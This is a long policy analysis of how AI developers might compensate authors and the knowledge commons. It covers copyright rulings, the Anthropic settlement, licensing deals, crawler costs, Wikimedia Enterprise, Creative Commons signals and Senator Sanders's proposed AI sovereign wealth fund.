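In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in the Bartz case. He held that training Claude on copyrighted books was fair use but storing pirated copies was not, according to Debevoise's *Anthropic and Meta Decisions on Fair Use* (2025). Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) calls this "a defence win that reads like a warning". Chhabria ruled only on the evidence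 presented, and suggested that other authors could win by showing that machine-written books were flooding their market. In February 2025 another federal judge had rejected fair use for a legal research tool that competed with the database it was trained on, and the developer appealed.

All three rulings came from trial courts, and the question remains open. In September 2026 the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting fair use in the New York Times' case against OpenAI. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who has defended fair use for decades, agreed with the department's legal analysis but distrusted its motives. According to *Ziff Davis CEO* (Shah, 2026), the department also said that requiring licences could hinder competition. Vivek Shah, whose publishing company is suing OpenAI, replies that licensing is already practical. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training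 data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that, five years after the memo, Anthropic defended training as fair use in its share prospectus while warning investors of the copyright risk.

In the European Union, which has no general fair-use rule, a 2019 directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. It gives research organisations a broader exception. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied the research exception to LAION, a non-profit that had copied a photographer's picture while building a dataset. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them.

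That same month, the High Court in London took a different view, holding that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because it did not store them. Getty had already dropped its claim over the training itself because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain.

In these cases, copyright owners did best when a company had pirated their work, competed directly with them, or built a model that repeated what they wrote. They had much less success arguing more broadly that a company had learned from their work and made money.

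### A settlement for piracy

The largest known payment to authors from an AI company follows this pattern. Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial for downloading pirated books. The class action covered as many as 7 million books, and losing it could have bankrupted the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the files.

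The *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California puts the payment at about $3,000 per work before deductions. The money compensates copyright owners for Anthropic's downloads from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It was unclear whether Anthropic had used those files for training, according to Bloomberg Government. Only about 500,000 books qualified, partly because many files were duplicates and partly because the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines.

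The lawyers' fees are about $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. That leaves roughly $2,800 per book. The lawyers for the authors and publishers proposed that author and publisher split this evenly for most non-educational books unless a contract says otherwise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025), so a typical author might get $1,400. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website said it expected to send the first instalment, about 70 percent of each award, in the week of 23 November.

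A company can avoid this kind of claim cheaply. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic began buying and scanning printed books in 2024 instead of pirating more. The company pays for only one copy of each book, and the author gets nothing from the sale if that copy is second-hand.

### Who gets the money from licences

AI companies also buy data voluntarily. Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly reported data deals, of which 26 were for news, 16 for images, 15 for academic work and 14 for posts by internet users. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals.

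Only 16 of the deals disclosed an amount, and these amounts totaled $677.3 million, less than half of the Bartz settlement. Just six mentioned a share for the people who made the data, and only one of those gave a figure, $2,500.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) found that 7 of 24 major deals paid the original creators. Le Monde, the French newspaper, gives its journalists 25 percent of the money. HarperCollins splits it evenly with its authors, and in a 2024 deal it offered them $2,500 per book, which is likely one author's payment for one title. The count of 7 in 24 probably makes the picture look worse than it is, because many journalists also earned a salary for the articles that their employers now license. A publisher that paid for the reporting has a reasonable claim to much of the fee.

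A forum that never paid its writers has a much weaker claim. By early 2024 Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences, according to Jia and colleagues, and passed none of it on to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, which would come to 82 cents a year for each of the about 73 million people who used the site daily at the end of 2023. Most of them only read, so regular contributors could expect more, but hardly anyone could live on the payments.

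Most publishers appear to have sold their data for fixed sums. News Corp, for example, agreed to about $250 million over five years. A fixed sum is safe for the seller, but unlike the memo's shares, it doesn't grow if the model becomes far more profitable. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the prices and terms companies are agreeing to now will be hard to change once they become normal.

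### Bargaining as a group

An illustrator cannot negotiate alone with Google, which would hardly notice if one portfolio were missing from its training data. Thousands of illustrators together might have enough leverage, but if they agree on a common price they risk breaking antitrust law, which generally treats independent sellers who do so as a cartel.

RadicalxChange wants Congress to create a narrow exemption for copyright owners. It would work in three steps:

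1. Groups that meet certain conditions form joint negotiating bodies.
2. These bodies bargain in good faith with the large AI developers.
3. If the talks fail, an arbitrator sets terms that bind both sides.

The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which let American farmers sell through cooperatives without breaking antitrust law, is a precedent for letting copyright owners bargain collectively. The reasoning is that when a few powerful buyers face many small sellers, barring the sellers from bargaining together protects the buyers rather than competition. A bill to let news publishers bargain jointly with online platforms has repeatedly passed a Senate committee but never reached a full Senate vote. The Trump administration's proposed framework for AI legislation now recommends that Congress let copyright owners negotiate together.

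The exemption would let writers negotiate payment together, but it would not give them anything to withhold. The same administration supports OpenAI's fair-use defence, and if that defence succeeds, a developer could refuse the writers' demands and go on training for free. RadicalxChange correctly says that Congress could pass the exemption without settling the fair-use question, but without a ruling in the writers' favour, it would mainly help people who have something a developer cannot take, such as paywalled archives or unpublished work. Everyone else would depend on the arbitrator. If the arbitrator could charge for uses that the law otherwise allows for free, it would in effect be setting a levy, and AI companies would presumably fight that as hard as they would fight a tax.

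Musicians have bargained collectively for more than a century. A collecting society such as ASCAP in the United States sells a radio station one licence for all its members' songs. It deducts its running costs from the fees and divides the rest among its members, largely according to how often broadcasters and venues play each song.

Even with a full count of plays, how much each artist earns depends on the formula for dividing the money. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes the two main rules for music streaming. Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each, and one plays 90 songs by a pop star while the other plays 10 by a folk singer. The pro-rata rule pools the money and divides it by each artist's share of total plays, so the star gets $18 and the folk singer gets $2. The user-centric rule divides each subscriber's payment among the artists that subscriber played, so each artist gets $10.

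A language model does not record which works it used. Matthew Sag, a law professor, argues that for this reason a version of ASCAP, which collects and distributes royalties for songwriters and music publishers, would fail for language models. In his view, it would pay the large copyright owners who already have deals and almost nobody else, and would work more like a tax than like existing collective licences. According to an article in ProMarket, licensing also cannot supply text on the scale that leading models need.

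Sag is right that a collecting society could not pay writers according to how much each answer relied on their work, except perhaps when a chatbot searches the web and records the pages it opens. The society could instead divide its income among categories of work according to each category's share of the training data. It would still need to identify the authors within each category, which would give large publishers with tidy records a big advantage.

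Newstex's *Can statutory licensing fix the AI content crisis?* describes extended collective licensing, which could cover more people. A collecting society licenses every work of a certain kind unless its creator opts out, so a developer could get permission for millions of works at once. Finding the creators afterwards to pay them would be harder. In 2021 music streaming services gave an American collecting body about $424 million in royalties that they could not match to songwriters, and songs are much easier to identify than forum posts.

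### Anonymous writers and the dead

People who post anonymously would be among the hardest to pay. Someone who explained a software bug in 2011 may have forgotten their username, and probably agreed to terms that let the site reuse the post. A forum could send money to accounts that are still active, but it would have to ask for names and bank details, which many people posted anonymously to avoid giving. Copyright also gives little protection to short factual answers, however useful they are for training.

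Schemes that pay copyright holders leave out people who died long ago. In the United States and Europe, copyright generally lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so the heirs of a novelist who died in 1990 can still claim a share, but nobody can claim one for Isaac Newton. Yet a model that lacked Newton's mechanics would be much worse than one that lacked the novelist's books. Looking for Newton's descendants would make little sense. But if a scheme divides all the money among living authors and recent heirs, they profit from knowledge they inherited, which is what advocates of a common inheritance accuse AI companies of doing.

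The memo's plan for shares in proportion to contributions therefore needs a rule for shares that nobody can claim. Collecting societies often distribute unclaimed money among the members they can identify. If AI payments worked the same way, the shares of Newton and the anonymous programmer would go mostly to large publishers. It would be fairer to spend that money on things that keep knowledge available to everyone, such as libraries, archives and free reference sites.

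## Access conditions that make AI developers give something back

Libraries, archives and free reference sites could require AI developers who want their material to give something back, rather than wait for royalties that nobody claims. Programmers have shared software on such terms since the 1980s. But the terms may not apply to AI training at all, and the sums so far are small. Wikipedia's paid service for heavy users took in $8.3 million from all its customers in 2024–25, about a seventh of what Google alone pays Reddit each year.

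### How share-alike licences work

Copyright normally stops people from copying or changing someone else's program. In 1989 the programmer Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, published a licence that lets anyone do both. Its main condition is that anyone who passes on the program, or a new version of it, must also pass on the source code (the form people can read and edit) under the same licence. A company may build on the work of thousands of strangers without paying them, but it can't sell the result as a closed product. Wikipedia uses a Creative Commons licence that applies a similar "share-alike" rule to text and pictures.

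| Licence | What triggers the duty to share | What the user must share |
|---|---|---|
| GNU General Public License (GPL) | Giving anyone a copy of the program or a modified version | The source code |
| Affero GPL | The same, or letting people use a modified version over a network | The source code |
| Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike | Publishing an adaptation of the work | The adaptation, with credit for the original |

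None of these licences restricts private use, so a bank that rewrites a GPL program for its own staff doesn't have to share its changes with anyone. The Affero version dates from the 2000s, when web companies were running improved versions of free programs on their own servers. Their customers used the programs without receiving a copy, so the ordinary GPL did not require the companies to publish their improvements.

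AI developers can use the same gap. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million GPL programs. The GPL allows it to copy them onto its own machines. Training turns them into small adjustments to the model's numbers, and it is unclear whether those numbers count as a version of any of the programs. (The courts in Munich and London disagreed about much the same point in their cases on song lyrics and photographs.) The developer then sells access over the internet without giving anyone a copy of the model. Even the Affero licence would help only if a court decided that the model was a modified version of the code.

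The duty is clearest when a model reproduces a long stretch of someone's code and a company publishes it. In 2022, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over a coding assistant that they said reproduced code in this way without giving credit. By 2024 the judge had dismissed most of their claims but let one for breach of the licences go ahead.

### When a condition binds at all

A copyright licence gives permission on certain conditions, and those conditions bind only people who need the permission. If the law lets you photograph a house from the street, the owner can't make you pay for a licence to do so. Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026) accepts that, in many cases, the conditions in its licences do not apply to AI training. In some countries, exceptions to copyright make the training lawful whatever the licence requires.

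The American position depends largely on fair use, which higher courts have yet to settle. The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined cases of The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI. He approved the filing of 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

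The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, had asked to file a brief a week earlier. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation considers training ChatGPT probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably not. On this view, a developer whose chatbot looks up a Wikipedia article has to credit it and keep the material under the same open licence, but training on the whole encyclopedia creates no obligation under the licence. Wikimedia would give up leverage over developers, but the position suits an encyclopedia whose editors constantly learn from copyrighted books and newspapers.

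A contract can cover more than a copyright licence, because people can promise to pay even for things the law would let them do for free. The standard contract for seed samples works this way. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that in June 2026 publishers were adding "search-only" contracts to their websites' terms. They planned to bill AI companies for other scraping and sue those that didn't pay.

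Website owners may struggle to collect what their terms of use require from AI developers. A court would first have to find that a company accepted the terms when its crawler (the program that collects pages) loaded the site. In the United States, federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that amounts to private copyright. Judge Alsup relied partly on that principle in 2024, when he dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that had scraped its public posts. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so the terms would not bind a developer that gets the same text from a third party.

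### What AI use costs the commons

Knowledge is non-rival, but the servers that deliver it have limited capacity. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) cites figures that Wikimedia published in April 2025. Crawlers caused 65 percent of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic, and its bandwidth for downloading pictures, video and sound had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. During surges in traffic, it had trouble serving human readers.

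A website can serve its popular pages cheaply because it keeps copies of them close to its readers. Crawlers cost it more because they also request thousands of obscure pages that nobody has opened in months. PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations as 50% of crawls waste* reports that over half of the traffic from legitimate crawlers goes on fetching pages that haven't changed since the last visit. The figure comes from Cloudflare, which delivers and protects more than a fifth of all websites. In June 2026, bots of all kinds made 57.4 percent of the requests for web pages on its network.

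The share of crawler requests made for AI training rose from 22 percent in spring 2025 to 52 percent in June 2026, according to Cloudflare's own review, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it benefits if website owners worry about crawling, but Wikimedia's figures point in the same direction.

Few sites publish what crawlers cost them. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for free software, reported that a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 and added more than $5,000 to the site's bandwidth bill. That expense would be trivial for an AI company, but not for a small project funded by donations and a few advertisements.

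Losing visitors may do more damage than the bills, because a commons draws its contributors from its readers. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar forums in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. The comparison is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall. They also found that experienced users cut back as much as beginners, so the loss was not limited to easy questions.

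Wikipedia has suffered less, at least from Google. A University of Washington paper, described in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026), found that the AI summaries above Google's search results reduced visits from search to Wikipedia by about 5 percent. Google disputes the measure. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic to some of the most heavily crawled kinds of website fell by up to 40 percent in less than a year, but many other things could have contributed.

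Some owners have responded by blocking crawlers from their sites. Shayne Longpre and others, cited by Noroozian and colleagues, found that in the year to 2024 websites closed off about 28 percent of the text from the best-maintained sources in a widely used training corpus. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers by default on sites new to its network.

### Wikipedia's paying customers

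Wikimedia charges companies for a faster and more reliable supply of Wikipedia's content, which anyone may still download free. The paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, began operating commercially in 2022. A search engine company that needs every edit within seconds, in a form its software can use directly, can pay Wikimedia instead of scraping millions of pages and cleaning them up itself.

Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise financial report fiscal year 2024-2025* puts the service's revenue at $8.3 million, up from $3.4 million the year before, and its profit at $3.9 million. Thirteen commercial customers used the paid tier, though some were on trial plans and some gave support in kind. Over its first three and a half years, the service earned $646,000 more than it cost, or about one cent for each of Wikipedia's 65 million articles. The contracts have also reduced the burden of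 scraping, a benefit this figure doesn't include.

Wikimedia's next accounts should look better. Six more AI companies had signed up for its fastest APIs by January 2026, according to Briefly's *Six more AI outfits sign for Wikimedia's fastest APIs*. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that Wikimedia was also slowing down some scrapers by July. This gives companies another reason to pay.

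Still, Wikimedia cannot charge much more than it would cost a customer to download the free copy of Wikipedia and process it in-house. Reddit can ask for far more because it can refuse to supply its posts. Wikimedia could not withhold Wikipedia even if it wanted to, since its licence lets anyone with a copy pass it on.

Wikimedia also caps Enterprise's income at 30 percent of the Foundation's total revenue so that the Foundation won't come to depend on a few large companies. Enterprise now provides 4 percent of that revenue. At the Foundation's present size, the cap would allow about $62 million a year.

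### Creative Commons' signals

Creative Commons tried asking politely first. In June 2025 it published a draft of CC Signals, a set of machine-readable labels that the keeper of a collection could attach to it. Every label asked AI developers for credit, and three of them asked for something more:

- a direct contribution, meaning money or support in kind for whoever maintains the collection;
- a contribution to the wider commons;
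- openness, meaning that the AI system built with the data should itself be open.

The labels had no legal force. Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, pointed out at the launch that this made them mere preferences, unlike the traditional Creative Commons licences. Creative Commons' supporters made much the same point, and by April 2026 the organisation had accepted that signals without enforcement would not shift power.

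Creative Commons can't just add AI terms to its existing licences, which cover only copyright and related rights and are trusted because nobody may attach extra restrictions. In *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), it therefore proposed a separate legal tool for libraries, archives and other keepers of collections. Users who copy in bulk could face conditions, while research and other public-interest uses would face none. Creative Commons also decided that credit must become a requirement, starting with chatbots that look up specific pages, because their developers can easily name the source.

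The project has since shrunk. In July 2026, Creative Commons announced in *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* that it would develop the tool with a small group of pilot testers. In late November its website was still inviting collections to volunteer as pilot adopters. There is no finished tool yet, so the signals have not brought the commons any money.

### Charging crawlers automatically

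Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but a crawler can ignore it. Cloudflare can enforce a refusal because requests pass through its network before they reach the site. In July 2025 it began a private trial of "pay per crawl", which works like this:

1. The site's owner sets a price for a crawler, or chooses to block it or let it in free.
2. The crawler asks for a page.
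3. Cloudflare answers with a "payment required" code, a part of the web's design that had hardly ever been used, and states the price.
4. If the crawler asks again and agrees to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's owner and passes the money to the site.

A year later Cloudflare was already moving to "pay per use". A price per crawl is a poor measure of value, because a chatbot might fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. In one of the new experiments, the search company Ceramic.ai pays when a page appears in its results. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare disclosed no prices for these arrangements. Cloudflare's own review of the year doesn't give a total for what crawlers have paid either, though it counts more than 50 licensing deals between publishers and AI companies since 2023, most of them negotiated one at a time.

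Google is the hardest company to charge. It uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a site that blocks the crawler to protect its text also disappears from Google's search results. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google supplies about 88 percent of the visitors that websites get through referrals, and few sites could survive without them. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google has been expanding its own "pay-per-value" scheme for publishers. However, a website that depends on Google for visitors has little power to negotiate the price.

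Really Simple Licensing (RSL) gives websites a common way to state their terms. A site publishes a file that crawlers can read, in which it can require credit, a subscription, or a payment each time an AI uses its content in an answer. Another option, which Creative Commons helped design, is a contribution in money or in kind. The RSL Technical Steering Committee (2025) counted more than 1,500 organisations endorsing the standard when it published version 1.0 in December 2025.

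Sellers gave up nothing by endorsing RSL, and buyers were slow to follow. Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* warned that the terms might not be enforceable and that collective licensing carried antitrust risks. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo signed in November 2026 for its AI search engine, Scout. The body behind RSL, which is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective, would not disclose the fee. Yahoo had helped develop the standard, so the deal is weak evidence of whether other AI companies will sign.

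An advantage of Yahoo's blanket fee is that it is tied to revenue, so a small search company would owe little and a successful one would owe more. Publishers receive money according to how Yahoo uses their content. But, as with Reddit's deals, the money goes to whoever controls the website and may never reach the people who wrote the text. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes the same weakness in European licensing.

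### Licences for Māori and African data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, began by keeping its data closed. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days, which it used to build speech recognition for the language. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, Te Hiku is the data's guardian rather than its owner. Others need permission to use the data, and their use must benefit Māori. Te Hiku refused a foreign company's offer to buy recordings because the community could have ended up paying for tools made from its own voices.

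The licence protects those recordings but can't protect the language, because anyone can find Māori speech in broadcasts and videos online. When OpenAI released its Whisper speech system in 2022, it listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio among the training data, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence is less restrictive. Legal researchers led from the University of Pretoria developed it for African data. It gives broad permission to users in Africa and other developing countries, but requires users in rich countries to share benefits with the community that supplied the data. A start-up in Lagos could therefore build a Yoruba voice assistant without paying, while a company in California would have to offer something in return. Creative Commons cites the licence as one of the models for its new tool.

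Treating users differently is fair, since a flat fee would shut out the developers most likely to serve these languages. But it creates a loophole. The Californian company could open an office in Lagos, take the data on the easier terms and send it back to California, unless the conditions still apply after the data is transferred and someone checks that they are met.

No leading AI developer is known to have paid anything under either licence. Communities with small languages have some leverage, because another hundred hours of clear speech improves a Māori system far more than an English one. But a language with few speakers brings in little revenue, so a company that dislikes the terms may decide not to support it. Te Hiku's main return has been the tools it built itself.

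### Open models, data and computing time

AI developers could also give something back by releasing open models. An open model can reach far more people than a fee paid to one archive, and the developer can't take it back once others have downloaded it. But releasing a model doesn't cover an archive's bandwidth costs, and "open" can mean very little. Noroozian and colleagues complain that developers present openness as their way of giving back while outsiders still can't examine the models properly or see whose work went into them. A contribute-back condition would need to specify what the developer must release, including the code and a description of the training data.

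Requiring a developer to make a whole model open in return for one collection is also unrealistic. Wikipedia was only a tiny part of Olmo 3's pre-training corpus. If it could require every model trained on it to be open, a commercial developer would probably leave it out and accept a slightly worse model, or train on the many websites that repeat the same facts. A provider can't get more than the developer would lose by doing without its collection. Many providers bargaining together could get much more, if antitrust law let them.

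Shared training data may be a more useful return. Common Corpus, launched in March 2024, contains out-of-copyright and openly licensed material, including 21 million digitised newspapers. Pierre-Carl Langlais of the French start-up Pleias coordinated the project, with help from France's culture ministry and several AI groups. Open Future's *Common Corpus* (2024) reports 180 billion words in English and 110 billion in French. The corpus later grew to about 2 trillion tokens, a fifth or less of the text used to train each of the big commercial models.

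Common Corpus gives a small developer a lawful starting point without the licence fees that only the largest companies can afford. It skews towards older material, because most books and newspapers become free to use only decades after publication. It also can't require anyone to give something back, because nobody may attach copyright conditions to a newspaper from 1890. OpenAI can train on the collection as freely as Pleias can. Pleias does support one of the commons it draws on, as a customer of Wikimedia Enterprise.

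Computing time could be used to train models on such collections. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, mentions BigScience, a collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer. A cloud company could offer similar help cheaply by donating hours when its chips would otherwise be idle. But a million dollars of computing credit is worth much less to a library or an encyclopedia than a million dollars in cash, because credit can't be used to pay the people who check new articles and may tie the project to the donor's systems.

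### The price of closing the door

An access condition binds a developer only if refusing it means losing access. Otherwise it is just a request, like the suggested payments to the Cali Fund. But a site that blocks all machines also hurts people who would have done no harm. Creative Commons cites news publishers whose bot-blocking interferes with web archives, and X, which put its data behind a paywall that researchers often can't afford.

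Garrido-Merchán suggests a way around part of this problem, drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed how communities manage shared fisheries and irrigation systems. Lasting commons usually have rules about who may use the resource and what users must contribute. Hosting and checking articles take money and effort that can run out, so a commons can keep the knowledge free but charge heavy users for the labour and machines needed to provide it, as Wikimedia does. The payment then depends on running costs, as with the influenza laboratories, and not on what the companies earn.

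Timing limits these conditions too. A new rule can affect only new material and new visits, not text that developers have already copied. That favours charging developers when their chatbots look things up, rather than for training. A chatbot needs new access to answer questions about yesterday's election, much as a vaccine maker needs this year's influenza viruses. But payments for lookups will go mainly to sites with fresh information. A retired programmer who explained a bug in 2011 may earn nothing, because the model has already been trained on the explanation.

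Exempting research and other public-interest uses, as Creative Commons plans, would spare many of the people whom blocking now hurts. But it would also let commercial developers avoid the conditions by using data collected for research. LAION, the German non-profit that won its case over a photographer's picture, compiled its image collection for research, and Stability AI then used part of it to train a commercial image generator. Preventing this would require exempt researchers to pass the conditions on to anyone who gets data from them. They could then no longer post their datasets online for anyone to download, a common practice in open research.

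## Public ownership of AI companies through a wealth fund

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the US government to own half of every large AI company. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), introduced on 18 June 2026, would put the shares in a public fund. Congress could tax AI developers even if they had already copied all the text they wanted, whereas a website can charge them only while they still need something from it.

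The bill's findings repeat the argument from inherited knowledge, describing AI as a public resource whose value comes from "humanity's collective intelligence". However, the payments would go only to people in the United States.

### Which companies the bill covers

The bill's text applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. Four kinds of business count:

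- large data centres used for AI;
- the chips, computers and networking equipment inside them;
- models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about the scale of the leading models of 2023;
- advanced robots for commercial or industrial use.

This list goes well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* reports that it would include Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. The text defines a robot as a machine that uses AI to work at least partly without human control, which may also cover self-driving tractors. The tax isn't limited to American companies, though Congress would struggle to make a Taiwanese chipmaker issue shares.

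A company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would give up half of its ownership, so companies just below the threshold would have a strong reason to stop growing. They couldn't avoid the tax by splitting into smaller firms, because the bill adds together the sales of companies under common control.

Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the AI business within 90 days of the law's enactment. The new AI company could not share directors with the original company, lend to it or form joint ventures with it. Google, for example, would have to decide in that time whether a search engine that writes AI summaries is an AI business. Axios compares this to separating online from offline business in 1998, a distinction that soon stopped making sense.

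### How the state would get half

The companies would pay the tax only in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis from a conservative think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to give the government the required half. If it issued only 50, the government would own a third. The table shows what happens to such a company, worth $1 billion at the start, after the tax and two later events.

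| | Private shares | Public shares | Public stake | Value of one share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 0 | 0% | $10 million |
| After the tax | 100 | 100 | 50% | $5 million |
| The company gives its staff 20 new shares | 120 | 120 | 50% | $4.17 million |
| The company buys back 20 private shares | 100 | 120 | 54.5% | $4.17 million |

The tax leaves the company with the same money, buildings and models, but each existing share is worth half as much. An investor who owned 10 percent now owns 5 percent.

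Whenever the company issued shares to staff or investors, it would have to give the fund an equal number free (third row), so this isn't the one-time tax that Sanders's office describes. The bill has no provision for the fund to return shares when the company buys back its stock, so a large buyback from private investors would give the fund a majority (last row). American Action Forum misses this when it describes the government's stake as permanently fixed at 50 percent.

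The charge on new shares may do more economic harm than the original transfer. Suppose a company worth $1 billion, already half public, sells $100 million of new shares to build a data centre worth exactly what it cost. The company is now worth $1.1 billion, and the private half is worth $550 million. The new investors own $100 million of that, so the earlier private owners have $450 million, which is $50 million less than before. They would gain only if the data centre were worth more than twice its cost.

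Norway takes an even larger share of its oil companies' profits, but it also bears most of the cost when a project fails. Sanders's fund would take half the value of new investment without paying for any of it. AI companies could avoid the problem by borrowing or spending their own profits, but unprofitable ones would have to borrow, which makes a company more likely to fail.

### Who would vote the shares

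A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund. The Senate majority leader would list candidates for four of its seven seats, and the Speaker of the House for the other three. The president would have to nominate members from these lists, and the Senate would confirm them. One seat would be reserved for labour, and others for people with experience in fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

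The bill gives the commission five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Earning a good return is not one of them. The commission would place representatives on each company's board. Directors normally have a legal duty to act in the interest of the company and its shareholders, but these representatives could pursue the five goals even at the shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it.

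This is far more control than Norway's oil fund has. The bill would give the fund half of each class of shares, so where founders hold shares with extra votes, the fund would get as many of those as the founders have. Sanders has written that the public would have equal representation on the boards, but the bill goes further by directing the commission to win as many seats as its shares allow. At most large American companies, every share votes on every seat, and some investors never vote. A fund with half the votes could therefore often choose the whole board.

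### The sum behind the $1,000 cheque

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office promises more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. Half of the companies' value is about $7 trillion, 5 percent of that is $350 billion, and dividing it among 340 million people gives $1,029 each.

The bill does not guarantee that anyone would receive this money. Each year, 5 percent of the fund's average value is "authorized to be appropriated", but Congress would have to pass a further law to release the money, and could release less or nothing. Congress would also choose among cheques, health care, education, housing and the environment. In Alaska, where legislators face a similar choice every year, the dividend has shrunk to $1,000 while the fund has grown.

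The fund may also lack the cash for payouts. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares. Axios reads this as a ban on selling, though the commission could perhaps sell some shares by choice. Congress could not count on that. Otherwise the money has to come from dividends, and the fund would receive only half of what each company paid out. For the fund to receive $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion.

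Large American companies pay dividends of a little over 1 percent of their market value on average, and many technology companies pay less. At 1 percent, the fund would receive $70 billion, or $206 per person. OpenAI has no profit to distribute, and its internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The fund's directors could press profitable companies to pay more, and companies might also prefer dividends because buybacks could give the fund a majority. But companies can't spend money paid out as dividends on new chips, and the growth Sanders's office expects depends on those chips.

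The $7 trillion figure is uncertain too. It depends on investors valuing the companies as highly after the law as before, even though a commission with no duty to make money would hold half the votes. If the companies lost a third of their value, 5 percent of the fund would be $686 per person.

The fund would hold shares in a single industry, and if their prices fell, it would lose half of whatever the companies lost. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would indeed have paid nothing for its shares, but people's payments would fall. Alaska softens such falls by averaging its fund's value over five years. Sanders's bill averages only the months of the current year, so a crash would cut the permitted payout almost at once.

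Axios raises another objection, that diluting existing shareholders takes money from pension funds and ordinary savers. Divided equally, the $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600 per person. Someone with $41,000 of the affected shares would lose about the same amount. Anyone with less would gain on paper, and that is probably most Americans. But they could not sell their part of the fund or borrow against it, as they can with their own savings. (Foreign investors, including Norway's oil fund, would lose half of their stakes and get nothing back.)

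### OpenAI's fund and its 5 percent offer

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper, two months before Sanders's bill. The fund would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains the reasoning. If machines do more of the work, more income will go to the people who own them, so spreading ownership is a way to share that income.

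The fund in OpenAI's paper would pay its returns directly to citizens. It would invest in a broad mix of AI companies and other businesses, which would make it safer than Sanders's fund. But as The Decoder notes, the paper leaves governments and AI companies to work out where the money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

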